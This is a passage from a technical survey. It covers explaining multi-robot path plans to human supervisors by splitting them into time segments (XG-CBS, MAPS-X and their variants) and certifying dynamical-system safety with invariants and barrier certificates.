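The gap does not arise for robots that move continuously. In *MAPS-X*, Kottinger, Almagor and Lahijanian (2020) extend the scheme to such robots and let neighbouring time intervals share end points. If one picture ends at 8.31 seconds, the next starts at 8.31 seconds, so no movement falls between the two pictures. They remark that disjoint segments then imply that the robots do not collide. Finding the cuts takes more computation, because the program has to compare each new piece of path with everything in the current segment, and the running time grows with the square of the plan's length. The program considers only cuts at multiples of a fixed time step,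 so it finds the smallest number of pictures only for cuts at those times.

### Wide robots and late robots

A picture that shows each robot's path as a line leaves out the robot's width. Two robots half a metre wide would collide if they passed each other on lines 30 centimetres apart, even though the lines don't touch. On a grid, designers usually deal with this by assuming that every robot fits inside its cell.

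That assumption is enough to rule out collisions while robots stand in their cells, but not always while they move between them. Suppose A leaves a cell northwards while B enters it from the west at the same speed. Halfway through the step, their centres are only about 0.71 cell widths apart. Two round robots 0.8 cell widths in diameter would therefore collide, even though each fits inside a cell. The published definition permits this manoeuvre. It always falls on a cut, for the same reason as a swap, so the original pictures never show it.

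In *MAPS-X*, Kottinger and colleagues compare the lines along which robots travel and note that the definition extends easily to robots with two-dimensional shapes. The planner would then draw each path as a band as wide as the robot. Bands can touch where lines would not, so some plans will need more pictures.

Delays are harder to show. In the plan with p, x, q and r, the pictures would look the same whether B was due in x one step or twenty steps after A. The supervisor can't see how much delay the plan tolerates and has to rely on a program to check the delay limit.

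Within a segment, however, timing doesn't matter. No other robot uses a robot's locations until the segment ends, so the robot can safely slow down or stop. A fleet can take advantage of this if its pictures overlap by one position, as described above. Each robot drives to its last position in the current picture and waits there until all the others have arrived, and then the fleet starts on the next picture. As long as the robots stay on their paths, no delay can cause a collision. But all robots must wait for the slowest one at every cut, and a single breakdown eventually stops the whole fleet.

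Other research repairs the plan after a delay. *When Agents Break Down in Multiagent Path Finding* (2025) models robots that malfunction and lose turns. A delayed robot keeps to its route but spends an extra turn in one location, and working robots may be made to wait too. Kottinger, Geft and colleagues (2023), in *Introducing Delays in Multi-Agent Path Finding*, also delay additional robots so that the fleet can finish the old plan safely. They prove that even approximating the smallest number of extra delays is hard, but their algorithm found the optimum for very large numbers of robots in a time comparable to leading replanning methods. These repairs keep the routes but change when robots reach the crossings. The old cuts may then no longer separate the paths, so the supervisor needs new pictures.

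### Shared lanes

The scheme works worst where robots follow one another. Almagor and Lahijanian illustrate this with a corridor that several robots must use. If the robots drive through back to back, they finish quickly, but almost every step needs its own picture because a robot enters a cell that the robot in front has just left. If each robot waits until the previous one has reached its goal, one picture per robot is enough, but the plan takes far longer.

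For five robots and a corridor of ten cells, the numbers work out as follows:

| How the robots use the corridor | Time steps | Pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Back to back | 16 | 14 |
| Each enters when the one ahead starts on the second half | 32 | 6 |
| Each waits until the one ahead has reached its goal | 56 | 5 |

The minimum is five segments, because all five robots use the first cell and each must do so in a different segment. Allowing a sixth segment saves 24 steps, so a planner that always minimizes the number of segments can produce a much longer plan.

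Some planners send robots along preferred lanes, called highways, that other robots have already used successfully. Almagor and Lahijanian point out that this conflicts with their scheme, since robots can share a lane only in separate segments. They suggest looking for highways wide enough for robots to travel side by side. If robots drive in a row in the same direction at a safe distance, a supervisor could probably judge the plan without any cuts, but it scores on the index as one of the most complicated plans possible.

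The number of pictures needed also depends on the planner's grid. In another of their examples, two robots have to get from one room to another through a corridor wide enough for both. On a coarse grid, the corridor is a single row of cells, so one robot waits until the other is through, and the best explanation takes two pictures. On a finer grid, the corridor has two rows, so the robots drive side by side and one picture is enough.

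### How many pictures the test plans needed

Almagor and Lahijanian tried the scheme on standard test maps of 32 by 32 cells, some of them empty, some with random obstacles and some divided into rooms. For each problem they compared the shortest plan with the plan that needed the fewest pictures. These are five of the 24 results they report:

| Map | Robots | Shortest plan | Plan with the fewest pictures |
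|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 4 | Length 45, index 2 | Length 53, index 1 |
| Random obstacles | 8 | Length 57, index 4 | Length 61, index 3 |
| Random obstacles | 7 | Length 46, index 4 | Length 64, index 3 |
| Rooms | 2 | Length 46, index 2 | Length 48, index 1 |
| Rooms | 3 | Length 46, index 2 | Length 76, index 1 |

The last two rows come from the same map. Reducing the explanation to one picture adds two steps with two robots and 30 with three.

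In 23 of the 24 cases in Almagor and Lahijanian's table, the plan with the fewest pictures needed one picture fewer than the shortest plan, and in the remaining case it needed the same number. In ten cases it was more than 20% longer. Their conclusion that the plans with the fewest pictures are mostly not much longer than the shortest ones is therefore generous. Few warehouse managers would accept a plan that much longer to show the supervisor three pictures instead of four.

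Their other conclusion has better support. The shortest plans never needed more than four pictures, so a planner can often ignore explanations while planning and split the finished plan into pictures afterwards. But no test had more than eight robots, and several cases come from the same map with one robot added each time. The table also leaves out several problems on which the search ran out of time or memory, and harder problems might well need more pictures.

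The second experiment used three disc-shaped robots with realistic steering and acceleration, which moved continuously among obstacles. To apply the scheme, Almagor and Lahijanian divided the floor into square cells and gave each robot a controller that steers it from the centre of one cell to the centre of the next without entering any other cell. Every move takes as long as the slowest one, which keeps the robots in step. If the paths are disjoint on the grid, they are then disjoint on the real floor too. They repeated the test with three cell widths:

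| Cell width | Shortest plan | Plan with the fewest pictures |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Length 38, index 7 | Length 40, index 3 |
| 1 | Length 30, index 4 | Length 31, index 2 |
| 0.5 | Length 23.5, index 8 | Length 25.5, index 2 |

With the smallest cells, the number of pictures fell from eight to two while the plan became only 9% longer. These cells let the robots into a narrow corridor that the coarser grids had treated as blocked. The shortest plan needed eight pictures because it sent robots through this corridor one after another. The plan with two pictures used both the narrow corridor and a wider one. This is a single floor plan with three robots, so it shows that a plan can need far fewer pictures with little added length, but not how often this happens.

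### Crowded pictures

The index is the number of pictures, so it doesn't measure how much each one contains. A plan for 200 robots could have index 1 and still give the supervisor a drawing with 200 lines. A picture that covers a long time can be just as confusing. Kottinger, Almagor and Lahijanian give an example with nine robots in a large warehouse in *Explainable Multi-Robot Motion Planning via Segmentation*. A standard planner's solution needed seven pictures, while the solution from a planner that looks for simple explanations needed only two. The first covers times 0 to 6 and the second times 6 to 38, so most of the job is in one drawing.

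The experts whom Brandao and colleagues questioned said that plans for hundreds of robots are extremely hard to understand, and that even they sometimes lack a good intuition for what a good solution looks like. Reducing the number of pictures will not help much at that scale, so a designer could also limit the number of lines in each picture, for example by dividing a large floor into zones and drawing each zone separately. The supervisor would then have more pictures to check, and the drawing program would have to show any robot that crosses between two zones in the pictures of both zones.

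### Drones and aircraft

The pictures are flat, so the scheme best suits robots on a floor. One of Almagor and Lahijanian's two proposals for three dimensions is for the planner to split the space into layers and draw each layer as a separate flat map. They consider this reasonable for air traffic control, which already divides the sky into layers. A climbing aircraft would have to appear in the picture of every layer it passes through.

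For drones, which change height more freely, Almagor and Lahijanian suggest adding a viewpoint to each segment, chosen so that the paths don't cross when seen from there. If two paths shared a point in space, their drawings would share a point from every viewpoint, so a single view without crossings proves that the paths are disjoint. Some disjoint paths have no such view, because two drones that spiral around each other can have separate paths that cross from every angle. The planner would have to cut such a segment into shorter ones. Almagor and Lahijanian left computing suitable viewpoints to future research.

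### Whether supervisors see the crossings

The scheme depends on people quickly noticing whether lines cross. Almagor and Lahijanian justify this premise by saying that the brain identifies line intersections very early, in the primary visual cortex. They cite two animal studies, one that recorded from single neurons in cats and one that imaged the visual cortex of macaques. How neurons respond to patterns is only indirect evidence that a supervisor can find the one crossing among twenty lines, or be certain that there is none.

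Kottinger, Almagor and Lahijanian also justify the scheme by saying, in *Explainable Multi-Agent Motion Planning*, that it is nearly impossible to check a plan by video if it has more than three robots. That is plausible, but they report no experiment in which people checked the same plans by video and by pictures.

Later studies with human participants did not fill this gap. Brandao and colleagues did not test segment pictures with their experts. *maPO* (Muppasani, Dey and colleagues, 2026) describes software that can generate segment pictures along with written answers to questions about a plan. In the study, 28 computer science students and staff compared the written answers with raw planner logs and preferred the written answers in 159 of 167 choices. The comparison did not include the pictures, and participants rated clarity rather than searching for collisions.

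*Temporal segmentation in multi agent path finding with applications to explainability* (Almagor, Kottinger and Lahijanian, 2024), the journal version of the scheme, adds four variants of a faster type of search for plans with few segments and tests the planning algorithms on benchmark problems. Its abstract replaces the 2020 abstract's appeal to human cognition with the aim of giving a "supervising entity" as little information as possible, and it mentions no test on people. Before relying on the pictures, a site would have to test its own supervisors, for instance by hiding collisions in some of the plans and counting how many the supervisors find.

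## Planning for paths that are easy to check

A site that uses segment pictures can let its planner find a plan as usual and then cut it into pictures. The cutting takes one pass through the timetable, but the supervisor gets however many pictures the plan needs. Alternatively, the site can set a limit *r* and have the planner search for a plan with an index of at most *r*.

Cutting the finished plan was usually good enough on the standard test maps that Almagor and Lahijanian used, with up to eight robots, because the shortest plans never needed more than four pictures. In their test with three robots that steer and accelerate realistically, the shortest plans needed up to eight pictures. When Kottinger and colleagues ran an ordinary planner for 30 robots on a floor of 33 by 33 cells, its plans needed about 24 pictures on average. Few supervisors could check 24 drawings of 30 lines each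 before the robots have to move.

### Why the search is hard

Almagor and Lahijanian prove that deciding whether a plan with at most *r* pictures exists is NP-complete. A program can quickly check a proposed solution to an NP-complete problem, but no known algorithm finds a solution quickly in every case.

The proof that the problem is hard uses plans with a single picture. (The paper writes this case as *r* = 0, although its own definition gives such a plan index 1.) Each robot needs a path from its start to its goal, and no location may lie on two paths. Timing no longer matters, so this is the classic problem of finding disjoint paths in a graph. That problem was already known to be NP-hard even for two robots if the map can contain one-way connections. For maps without them, the hardness result that Almagor and Lahijanian cite allows any number of robots rather than fixing it at two.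 The two-robot result therefore applies to maps with one-way aisles, but not automatically to an open floor where robots can drive in any direction.

Ordinary path finding is much easier for two robots. A program can go through all pairs of positions, and the number of pairs grows only with the square of the number of locations.

To show that solutions are quick to check, Almagor and Lahijanian prove that the planner never needs an extremely long plan. Within one picture, a robot never needs to drive in a loop, because it can wait instead without touching another robot's path. The planner can also delete any step in which all robots wait. On a map with *n* locations, each picture therefore covers at most about *n* steps, and the whole plan at most about *n* · *r*. If *r* is very large, the planner can take the shortest plan, whose length is at most proportional to *n*³, and give every step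 its own picture.

The plan and its cuts thus certify that a plan with at most four pictures exists, but they provide no evidence for the claim that none exists. The lower-bound certificates of Dold and colleagues don't provide it either, because they concern a plan's cost, not its number of pictures.

### What the search has to remember

Suppose robot A is at the loading dock at time 10, having come either through the corridor or around the shelves. An ordinary planner can treat these as the same situation, because future collisions depend only on where the robots are now and where they go next. A planner that counts pictures has to distinguish them, because if A used the corridor during the current segment, robot B can't enter it without starting a new picture. The planner therefore has to store which robot, if any, has visited each location since the current segment began.

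For *k* robots and *n* locations, an ordinary search has at most *n*ᵏ combinations of positions to consider. With the history, the number rises to

*n*ᵏ · (*k* + 1)ⁿ,

because each location is either unvisited or belongs to one of the *k* robots. Two robots on a floor of 4 by 4 cells have 256 combinations of positions, but about 11 billion combinations of positions and histories. Many of these can never occur, but the number still grows exponentially with the size of the floor.

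Almagor and Lahijanian's first planner searched this space directly, for all robots at once, and often ran out of time or memory. They also translated the problem into a logical formula for a general-purpose solver, but their preliminary version performed very badly. They suggested choosing *r* − 1 intermediate formations of the fleet and connecting them with disjoint paths, but left this to future research.

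### Conflict-Based Search

Conflict-Based Search, which Sharon and colleagues published in 2015, avoids planning for all robots at once. It works as follows:

1. Find the shortest path for each robot, ignoring the other robots.
2. Look for a collision in the resulting plan. If there is none, return the plan.
3. If robots A and B are both in cell v at time *t*, make two copies of the plan. In one copy, forbid A to be in v at time *t* and find a new path for A. In the other, do the same for B.
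4. Add both copies to a queue, take out the plan with the lowest cost and return to step 2.

Splitting the plan this way never loses a solution, because in any collision-free plan at least one of the two robots is somewhere else at time *t*. The copies form a tree, and prohibitions accumulate in a separate list along each branch.

Kottinger and colleagues call the method "decentralized" because it plans for one robot at a time, but it runs on a single processor with complete information about the fleet. Almagor and colleagues explain this in the 2024 journal version, where they call the method "decoupled". Readers might take the earlier term to mean that each robot does its own planning.

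### Adding the pictures

Kottinger and colleagues extended this method to limit the number of pictures and called the result Explanation-Guided Conflict-Based Search (XG-CBS). It resolves collisions as before. If a plan has no collisions but needs more than *r* pictures, XG-CBS looks at its segmentation conflicts, the places where the cutting algorithm had to start a new picture because a robot entered a cell that another robot had already visited in the same segment.

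In the earlier four-step example, A is in x at time 2 and B enters x at time 3, which forces a cut. If only one picture is allowed, XG-CBS makes two copies of the plan and adds a constraint to each. In one copy A cannot be in x at time 2, and in the other B cannot be in x at time 3. For an ordinary collision, both constraints would have the same time, but here each has the time when that robot is in x.

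A plan can have several segmentation conflicts, and XG-CBS makes a pair of copies for each, which is necessary if the limit is higher than one. Suppose the limit is two pictures and the current plan needs three. One of its conflicts is that A is in x at time 2 and B is in x at time 3. An acceptable plan might include the same two visits, with its only cut between them, and both copies for that conflict would exclude it. But the current plan has another segmentation conflict at a later cut, and a single cut can't separate both pairs of visits. At least one of the four copies therefore still allows the acceptable plan. The pseudocode in the paper's appendix handles only one conflict per plan, so programmers should follow the main text.

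XG-CBS also examines plans in a different order from Conflict-Based Search, which commonly starts with the plan with the shortest total path length. XG-CBS starts with the plan with the lowest index and uses total length only to break ties. Plans with collisions have no index, so XG-CBS treats each collision as the end of a segment and counts from there.

If path length has an upper limit, the tree of copies is finite. XG-CBS then always terminates and finds a plan within *r* pictures if one exists, provided that the search for each robot's path is complete, meaning that it finds a permitted path whenever there is one. On large maps, however, XG-CBS may take far too long to be practical.

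### Four ways to find one robot's path

For every copy, XG-CBS must find a new path for one robot, and the method it uses affects both its speed and its plans. Kottinger and colleagues compare four methods, all based on A\*, a standard algorithm that finds shortest paths using estimates of the remaining distance.

| Search | What it minimises | What it remembers | Complete? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A\* | Path length | Position and time | Yes |
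| XG-A\* | Number of pictures, then distance to the goal | Position, time and the path since the last cut | Yes |
| WXG-A\* | A weighted sum of pictures and path length | The same as XG-A\* | Yes |
| SR-A\* | Path length, while keeping to the existing pictures | Position and time | No |

**A\*** ignores the other robots' paths, except where a prohibition applies. It is fast but tends to make the smallest possible change. If XG-CBS forbids robot B from being in cell x at time 3, B may go through the next cell instead, which robot A has also visited. XG-CBS may need many such repairs before the number of pictures falls.

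**XG-A\*** takes the other robots' paths into account from the start. It tries every path that fits into one picture before any that needs two. If the other robots already force a cut at time 12, it can route the new path across theirs at exactly that time without adding a picture. But if no path fits into one picture, XG-A\* still has to try them all, even when there is an obvious direct route with two pictures. To shorten this search, Kottinger and colleagues exclude loops within a segment and switch to ordinary A\* once the path has reached the number of pictures that the other robots need anyway.

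**WXG-A\*** combines the two aims. For a weight *w* between 0 and 1, it minimises

*w* · (number of pictures) + (1 − *w*) · (estimated path length).

It accepts a detour of at most one step to save a picture when *w* = 0.5, and up to nine steps when *w* = 0.9. Path lengths are usually much larger than picture counts, so the pictures don't have much influence unless *w* is close to 1. Kottinger and colleagues found that the best value depends heavily on the problem and is hard to choose in advance.

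**SR-A\*** treats every cell that another robot visits during a segment as blocked for that whole segment. A path that avoids the blocked cells can't add a picture, so the search needs no history. But SR-A\* misses some solutions. Suppose robot B drives through robot A's starting cell late in the first segment. The published rule blocks this cell from the beginning, so SR-A\* finds no path for A, even if A would have left long before B arrives.

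### How well XG-CBS works

Kottinger and colleagues tested the methods on square grids with 9, 16 and 33 cells a side. The smallest grid had 4 to 12 robots, the middle one 5 to 20, and the largest 10, 20 or 30. For each combination of grid and number of robots, they ran 100 different problems and gave each algorithm five minutes per problem. They first ran ordinary Conflict-Based Search, divided its plan into pictures and used the number of pictures as the limit for XG-CBS. They then kept lowering the limit until XG-CBS ran out of time.

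SR-A\* did best on the largest grid. With 30 robots, it reduced the number of pictures from about 24 to 6. Although it can miss solutions in theory, it solved about as many problems as ordinary Conflict-Based Search in about the same time, sometimes less. Plain A\* found shorter paths than SR-A\* but usually needed more pictures.

Kottinger and colleagues left out XG-A\* and WXG-A\* on the largest grid because both almost always timed out. On smaller grids, XG-A\* often started with fewer pictures than plain A\*, but A\* usually ended up with fewer within the five minutes because each of its searches was so much faster. XG-A\* did better only in the most crowded setting, with 12 robots on 81 cells. WXG-A\* often solved more of the small problems than any other method, including ordinary Conflict-Based Search.

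The reported computation times exclude runs that timed out without a solution. A method that solves only the easy problems can therefore look faster than it is, so the times are meaningful only alongside the success rates.

Individual examples show how strongly the best choice depends on the problem. In these four, Kottinger and colleagues gave XG-CBS up to 15 minutes to reach the lower number of pictures:

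| Problem | Pictures | With A\* | With XG-A\* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four robots at a road crossing | From 2 to 1 | Not solved | 0.05 seconds |
| Robots following one another | From 6 to 2 | Not solved | 128.1 seconds |
| Many overlapping paths | From 5 to 2 | Not solved | 113.9 seconds |
| Small changes to the shortest plan are enough | From 6 to 2 | 0.44 seconds | Not solved |

At the road crossing, very few plans can be shown in one picture, and these are very different from the shortest plan. A\* searches mostly small variations of the shortest plan, while XG-A\* searches directly for plans with disjoint paths. In the last example, the two-picture plan is very similar to the shortest one, so A\* finds it almost immediately. XG-A\* does worse there because it also considers many large detours.

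A plan that needs fewer pictures can also help the robots. Kottinger and colleagues mention drones on cables, which tangle when the drones' paths cross. A plan with a low index would reduce the tangling even if no supervisor looked at it.

### Robots that can't turn on the spot

XG-CBS needs a grid or another graph. A robot that steers like a car can't always follow a path on a grid, because it needs room to turn and time to brake. For such robots, Kottinger and colleagues developed MAPS-X, which adds segmentation to an existing planner, X.

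X must be a planner that builds a tree of possible movements. It treats the whole fleet as one large robot. Starting from the fleet's initial state, it repeatedly picks a random target state, selects a state already in the tree and simulates steering from there towards the target. If the movement causes no collision, X adds the new state to the tree. It stops when all robots have reached their goals.

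MAPS-X counts how many pictures it takes to explain the route from the start to each new state, and rejects the state if the number exceeds the limit. Counting makes each step slower, but the tree never contains a route that the supervisor couldn't check. A variant called Lazy MAPS-X builds the tree without counting, and divides a plan into pictures only when the plan is complete. If there are too many pictures, it removes the unsuitable part from the tree and continues searching.

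Kottinger and colleagues compared MAPS-X with the lazy variant in 200 runs per setting, using the RRT planner as X. With two car-like robots in an open space and no limit on pictures, the lazy variant took 3 seconds on average and MAPS-X took 4. With a limit of one picture and 30 seconds per run, MAPS-X found a plan in 90.5% of runs and the lazy variant in only 7.2%. In a congested space with a limit of 100 seconds, MAPS-X succeeded in 85% of runs and the lazy variant in none. Random growth rarely produces a plan with a single picture, and each failure forces the lazy variant to repair its tree.

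The results for three robots in a hallway show what each picture costs in planning time:

| Limit on pictures | Runs with a solution | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 4.15 seconds |
| 3 | 100% | 4.4 seconds |
| 2 | 100% | 6.21 seconds |
| 1 | 93.5% | 28.61 seconds |

Limiting the plan to two pictures adds about two seconds, and limiting it to one adds more than 24 seconds. The times vary between runs, with standard deviations about as large as the averages, so a site with a fixed deadline should plan for much more than the average.

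A tight limit can also change how the robots behave. In a narrow corridor, with a limit of three pictures, MAPS-X let two robots follow each other closely in a zigzag. With a limit of two, one robot waited until the other was far ahead.

If a plan within the limit exists, the probability that MAPS-X finds one approaches 100% as the running time grows, provided that X has the same property for ordinary plans. MAPS-X can never establish that no such plan exists, so a timeout means only that it found no certificate.

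MAPS-X treats the fleet as one robot, so the search space grows exponentially with the number of robots, and none of the published tests had more than three. In a 2023 summary of this research, Kottinger and colleagues still listed as future work a planner that handles continuous movement but plans for each robot individually.

### Recent work on other questions

Newer research has mostly added other kinds of explanation. Bogatarkan's *Flexible, Lifelong, Explainable, and Robust Solutions for Multi-Agent Path Finding Problems*, published in December 2025, describes a system that lets an engineer modify a plan and check whether it still works. The system reports why a modified plan fails, such as a collision or a low battery, and may suggest a better plan when the modified one works.

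Bogatarkan also studies what happens when robots join or obstacles move while a plan is under way. In the latest version of the software, planning everything again was faster than repairing the old plan, but it sometimes changed the robots' routes greatly, which can distract or endanger people who work among them. Bogatarkan therefore keeps each existing robot inside a "tunnel" made up of its old path and the cells within a chosen distance of it. This could also help a supervisor who has just approved the old plan, since the new pictures would look similar. But the method does not limit the number of pictures, so the site would have to cut the new plan and check that there are not too many.

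*Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) describes software that explains to users why a machine doesn't take the path they expected. The software tests a path that works in the user's simplified model against the machine's actual dynamics. If the path is impossible, the software shows the user which stretch is responsible. All other paths containing that stretch must also fail, so the software can skip them. The explanation might tell a supervisor why a robot takes a detour, but it provides no evidence that the fleet won't collide.

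### Choosing a method

The published comparisons cover small numbers of problems and come mainly from the researchers who designed the methods. They suggest the following procedure, which a site should test on its own floor plans:

1. Set three limits: the number of pictures the supervisor can check, the extra time the robots may take, and the time available for planning.
2. Run the existing planner and cut its plan into pictures. If there are few enough, use this plan.
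3. If there are too many and the robots move on a grid, run XG-CBS. On a large floor, start with SR-A\*. On a small one, run A\* and XG-A\* side by side, because each can solve problems in under a second that the other can't solve in 15 minutes.
4. If the robots' dynamics rule out a grid and there are only two or three of them, use MAPS-X. The lazy variant is worth trying only if most plans already meet the limit.
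5. If planning time remains, lower the limit by one picture and search again. Keep the plan with the fewest pictures among those that respect the limit on extra time.

Whichever method the site uses, the program that counts pictures during planning must use the same rule as the program that draws them. XG-CBS counts by the original definition. If the site's pictures also show the moves between segments, lines will touch in some plans that XG-CBS accepts, and the supervisor will have to reject those plans.

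The choice of method may also stop working when the site changes, for example when it adds robots or moves shelves. These are the most likely signs:

| Sign | Probable cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| XG-A\* times out | The floor is too large, or no plan meets the limit | SR-A\*, or one more picture |
| A\* times out on a small floor | Plans with few pictures need large detours | XG-A\* |
| SR-A\* finds no plan | It may have missed one | A\* or XG-A\*; do not report the task as impossible |
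| Robots take long detours or wait for a long time | The limit on pictures is too strict | One more picture, or WXG-A\* with a lower weight on a small floor |
| Every method needs too many pictures | Many robots share a lane or a doorway | A finer grid if the lane is wide enough, or fewer robots at a time |

Sending fewer robots at a time means splitting one job into several plans, each approved separately. The supervisor may still check as many pictures in total, but has more time for each set, and a mistake in one approval affects fewer robots. If the job can't be split, the supervisor has to rely on a program that checks the timetable.

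## Showing that a moving system stays safe

Many controllers, such as the software that keeps a drone level or a robot in its lane, run for as long as the machine does, so a checker can't go through them from beginning to end as it can with a timetable. The supervisor still needs to know that the machine will never reach a bad state, whichever permitted position it starts from.

### A time for reaching, a set for never reaching

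A point in the plane starts at (1, 0). Each step turns it by 30 degrees around the origin and multiplies its distance from the origin by 0.9, so the point spirals inwards.

Someone can certify that the point reaches the region where x is −0.5 or less by giving the number of steps, 5. The checker computes five steps, gets x ≈ −0.51 and accepts.

Now let everything at or beyond x = 1.2 be forbidden, and let the claim be that the point never gets there. A checker that has computed a million harmless steps hasn't ruled out a bad one later. The evidence has to deal with all steps at once, and an invariant, a set that the system can never leave, does this. Almagor, Chistikov and colleagues (2018), in *O-Minimal Invariants for Linear Loops*, give three checks for a proposed set:

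1. The set contains the starting point.
2. One step from any point in the set leads to a point in the set.
3. The set has no point in common with the forbidden region.

The first two checks guarantee that the set contains every position the system will ever reach. The third guarantees that none of these positions is in the forbidden region.

The unit disk, meaning all points at distance 1 or less from the origin, passes all three. The starting point is at distance 1. Turning a point doesn't change its distance from the origin, and shrinking reduces a distance of at most 1 to at most 0.9. Every forbidden point is at least 1.2 from the origin. This arithmetic proves that the system stays safe over infinitely many steps, without any simulation.

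The second check applies to every point in the set, including points that the system never visits. The square with corners at (±1, ±1) contains the whole spiral and does not overlap the forbidden region, but one step takes its corner (1, 1) to about (0.33, 1.23), outside the square. The square is therefore not an invariant, even though the system is safe.

A valid invariant can also be too large to prove safety. If the forbidden region is instead everything at or above y = 0.8, the point is still safe, because it never rises above y ≈ 0.73. But the unit disk fails the third check because it contains forbidden points such as (0, 0.9). A smaller set works. It consists of the point's first three positions, roughly (1, 0), (0.78, 0.45) and (0.41, 0.70), together with the disk of radius 0.73. Each of the three positions leads to the next, the last one leads into the disk, and no step from inside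 the disk leaves it.

### Barrier certificates

A barrier certificate describes such a set with a function B that assigns a number to every state. The invariant consists of the states where B is zero or negative. For the unit disk, a suitable function is

B(x, y) = x² + y² − 1.

The value B is 0 at the start and at least 0.44 in the forbidden region. Each step changes B to 0.81 · B − 0.19, so if B is zero or negative, it never becomes positive.

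Robots move continuously, and engineers describe their motion with a differential equation ẋ = f(x), which gives the speed and direction of change in every state x. For such systems, Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues (2026), in *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems*, use these three conditions:

- B(x) > 0 in every unsafe state.
- B(x) ≤ 0 in every initial state.
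- Wherever B(x) = 0, the value of B is falling as the system moves. In symbols, ∂B/∂x₁ · f₁(x) + … + ∂B/∂xₙ · fₙ(x) < 0.

The last condition only concerns the boundary, because a continuous path can't get from a negative value to a positive one without passing through zero. A system that moves in steps can jump over the boundary, so its check has to cover the whole set.

If the spiral takes one second per 30-degree turn, its continuous version is

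dx/dt = −0.105x − 0.524y and dy/dt = 0.524x − 0.105y.

The rotation terms cancel, and B changes at a rate of −0.21 · (x² + y²). On the unit circle the rate is −0.21, so the disk is a valid certificate in continuous time too.

The "<" in the last condition matters. Suppose a point moves along a line at constant speed 1 from x = −1 to an unsafe state at x = 1, and let B(x) = x³. B is negative at the start and positive in the unsafe state, and its rate of change is zero where B = 0. If the condition used "≤" instead, B would count as a safety certificate even though the system reaches the unsafe state.

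A barrier certificate applies to every starting state in its set, with no time limit, so a site can certify a controller once and reuse the result for many jobs. This makes it more like the proofs in proof-carrying code than the certificate for a single plan.

### Which linear systems have an invariant

The spiral is a linear system, meaning that each step multiplies the state, a list of numbers, by a fixed matrix. Deciding whether the system ever enters a given region is easy for the two-dimensional spiral but can be hard for other linear systems. If the region is a flat surface, such as a plane in three dimensions, the question is the Skolem Problem, which *Rich Sequences and Decidability of Arithmetic Theories* (2026) lists as open in general. According to *Conjectural Decidability of the Skolem Problem* (2026), it is open even for sequences in which each number depends on the previous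 five. *On quantitative aspects of ideal membership certificate and GCD inequality for polynomials* (2026) reports that Luca, Ouaknine and Worrell have found a method that works if Cramér's conjecture about the gaps between prime numbers is true. If the region is everything on one side of a flat surface, like x ≥ 1.2, the question is the Positivity Problem, which is also hard.

Almagor and his co-authors therefore asked whether a certificate exists, which is a different question from whether the system is safe. The answer depends on which sets count as certificates. The system's own path is always an invariant, but nobody knows a general way to check that an infinite list of points misses a region. The 2018 paper permits "o-minimal" sets. Designers can define these with polynomials, exponentials and certain other functions, as long as every subset of the number line definable with those functions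 consists of finitely many points and intervals. This condition rules out infinite lists of separate points but allows all semi-algebraic sets, which are shapes defined by polynomial equations and inequalities, such as disks, boxes and cones.

The proof uses sets that Almagor and colleagues call trajectory cones. To build one, they keep the rate at which the system grows or shrinks, fill in the time between steps, and replace the directions the system takes with all those it comes arbitrarily close to. For the spiral, the directions repeat after 12 steps, so the cone consists of 12 line segments that run towards the origin. If each step turned the point by the smallest angle of a right-angled triangle with sides 3, 4 and 5, the directions would never repeat, and the cone would be the whole disk except its centre.

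Every o-minimal invariant must contain such a cone from some time onwards. Instead of searching through all possible sets, the algorithm can therefore check whether the cone avoids the forbidden region from some time onwards. If the cone does, the algorithm adds the finitely many earlier positions one by one and checks each of them. The finer set for the spiral, with three single points and a disk, has the same structure.

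*Invariants for Continuous Linear Dynamical Systems* (Almagor, Kelmendi and colleagues, 2020) extends the method to continuous time. The table lists both papers' results. "Decidable" means that some algorithm always finishes with the right answer, and in these cases it also constructs an invariant if one exists.

| Time | Forbidden region described by | Invariant covers | Does one exist? |
|---|---|---|---|
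| Steps | Polynomials | The whole path | Decidable |
| Steps | Polynomials and exponentials | The whole path | Decidable if Schanuel's conjecture holds |
| Continuous | Polynomials | The whole path | Decidable if Schanuel's conjecture holds |
| Continuous | Polynomials | The path after some time | Decidable |

The 2018 algorithm relies on Schanuel's conjecture, a statement in number theory about exponentials. If the conjecture is false, the algorithm may run forever, but it still never returns a wrong invariant.

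Continuous time is harder because of the beginning of the path. A stepwise system passes through finitely many points before any given time, and a program can test each one, but a continuous system passes through infinitely many. Even deciding whether a sum of exponentials reaches zero within a fixed period seems difficult, because the sum can touch zero without changing sign, and a numerical calculation can't distinguish a touch from a very near miss. The unconditional result in the last row avoids this problem by certifying only that the system stays out of the forbidden region after a certain time. It doesn't help a supervisor who needs to know whether the system is safe before then.

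Some safe systems have no certificate of this kind. Suppose a point moves around the unit circle, turning by the 3-4-5 angle at each step, and the point (0, 1) is forbidden. The moving point never lands there, but it comes arbitrarily close. By the 2018 theorem, every o-minimal invariant contains the entire circle, and therefore the forbidden point. The algorithm correctly reports that no invariant exists, but a supervisor would be wrong to conclude from this that the system is unsafe.

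These certificates suit a computer better than a person, and the ALGOCERT project intended them for a checker with unlimited computing power. A person can see that a disk in the plane misses a line. But a robot on a floor needs five numbers for its position, heading, speed and rate of turn, and nobody can draw a five-dimensional set. The second check also concerns every point in the set, so the checker has to reason with inequalities in all five variables. The supervisor can still read the claim and the assumptions, but has to leave checking the set to a program.

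### How designers find barrier certificates today

Most robots are not linear, and for them designers usually choose a form for B and search for a function that meets the conditions. The classical method uses sums of squares. A program can show that x² − 2xy + 2y² is never negative by rewriting it as (x − y)² + y², and standard optimisation software finds such rewritings quickly. Ren and Zhao (2026), in *Formal Safety Verification for Nonlinear Systems with Generative Barrier Certificate*, explain where the difficulty lies. They replace the condition on the boundary with one that holds everywhere,

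(rate of change of B) − λ · B < 0,

where λ is a second unknown function. On the boundary B is zero, so this gives the original condition. But the program now has to find B and λ together, and because they are multiplied, the search becomes NP-hard.

If someone supplies B, only λ remains unknown and the problem becomes easy. For the continuous spiral with B = x² + y² − 1, setting λ = −0.21 makes the left-hand side equal to −0.21 everywhere, which completes the proof.

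Ren and Zhao trained a language model to supply B. They produced the many solved examples this required by working backwards, first choosing a random function B and then constructing a system whose motion never increases B. The model's guess doesn't have to be trusted, because a conventional program then looks for λ. They report that this method is several orders of magnitude faster than traditional numerical methods.

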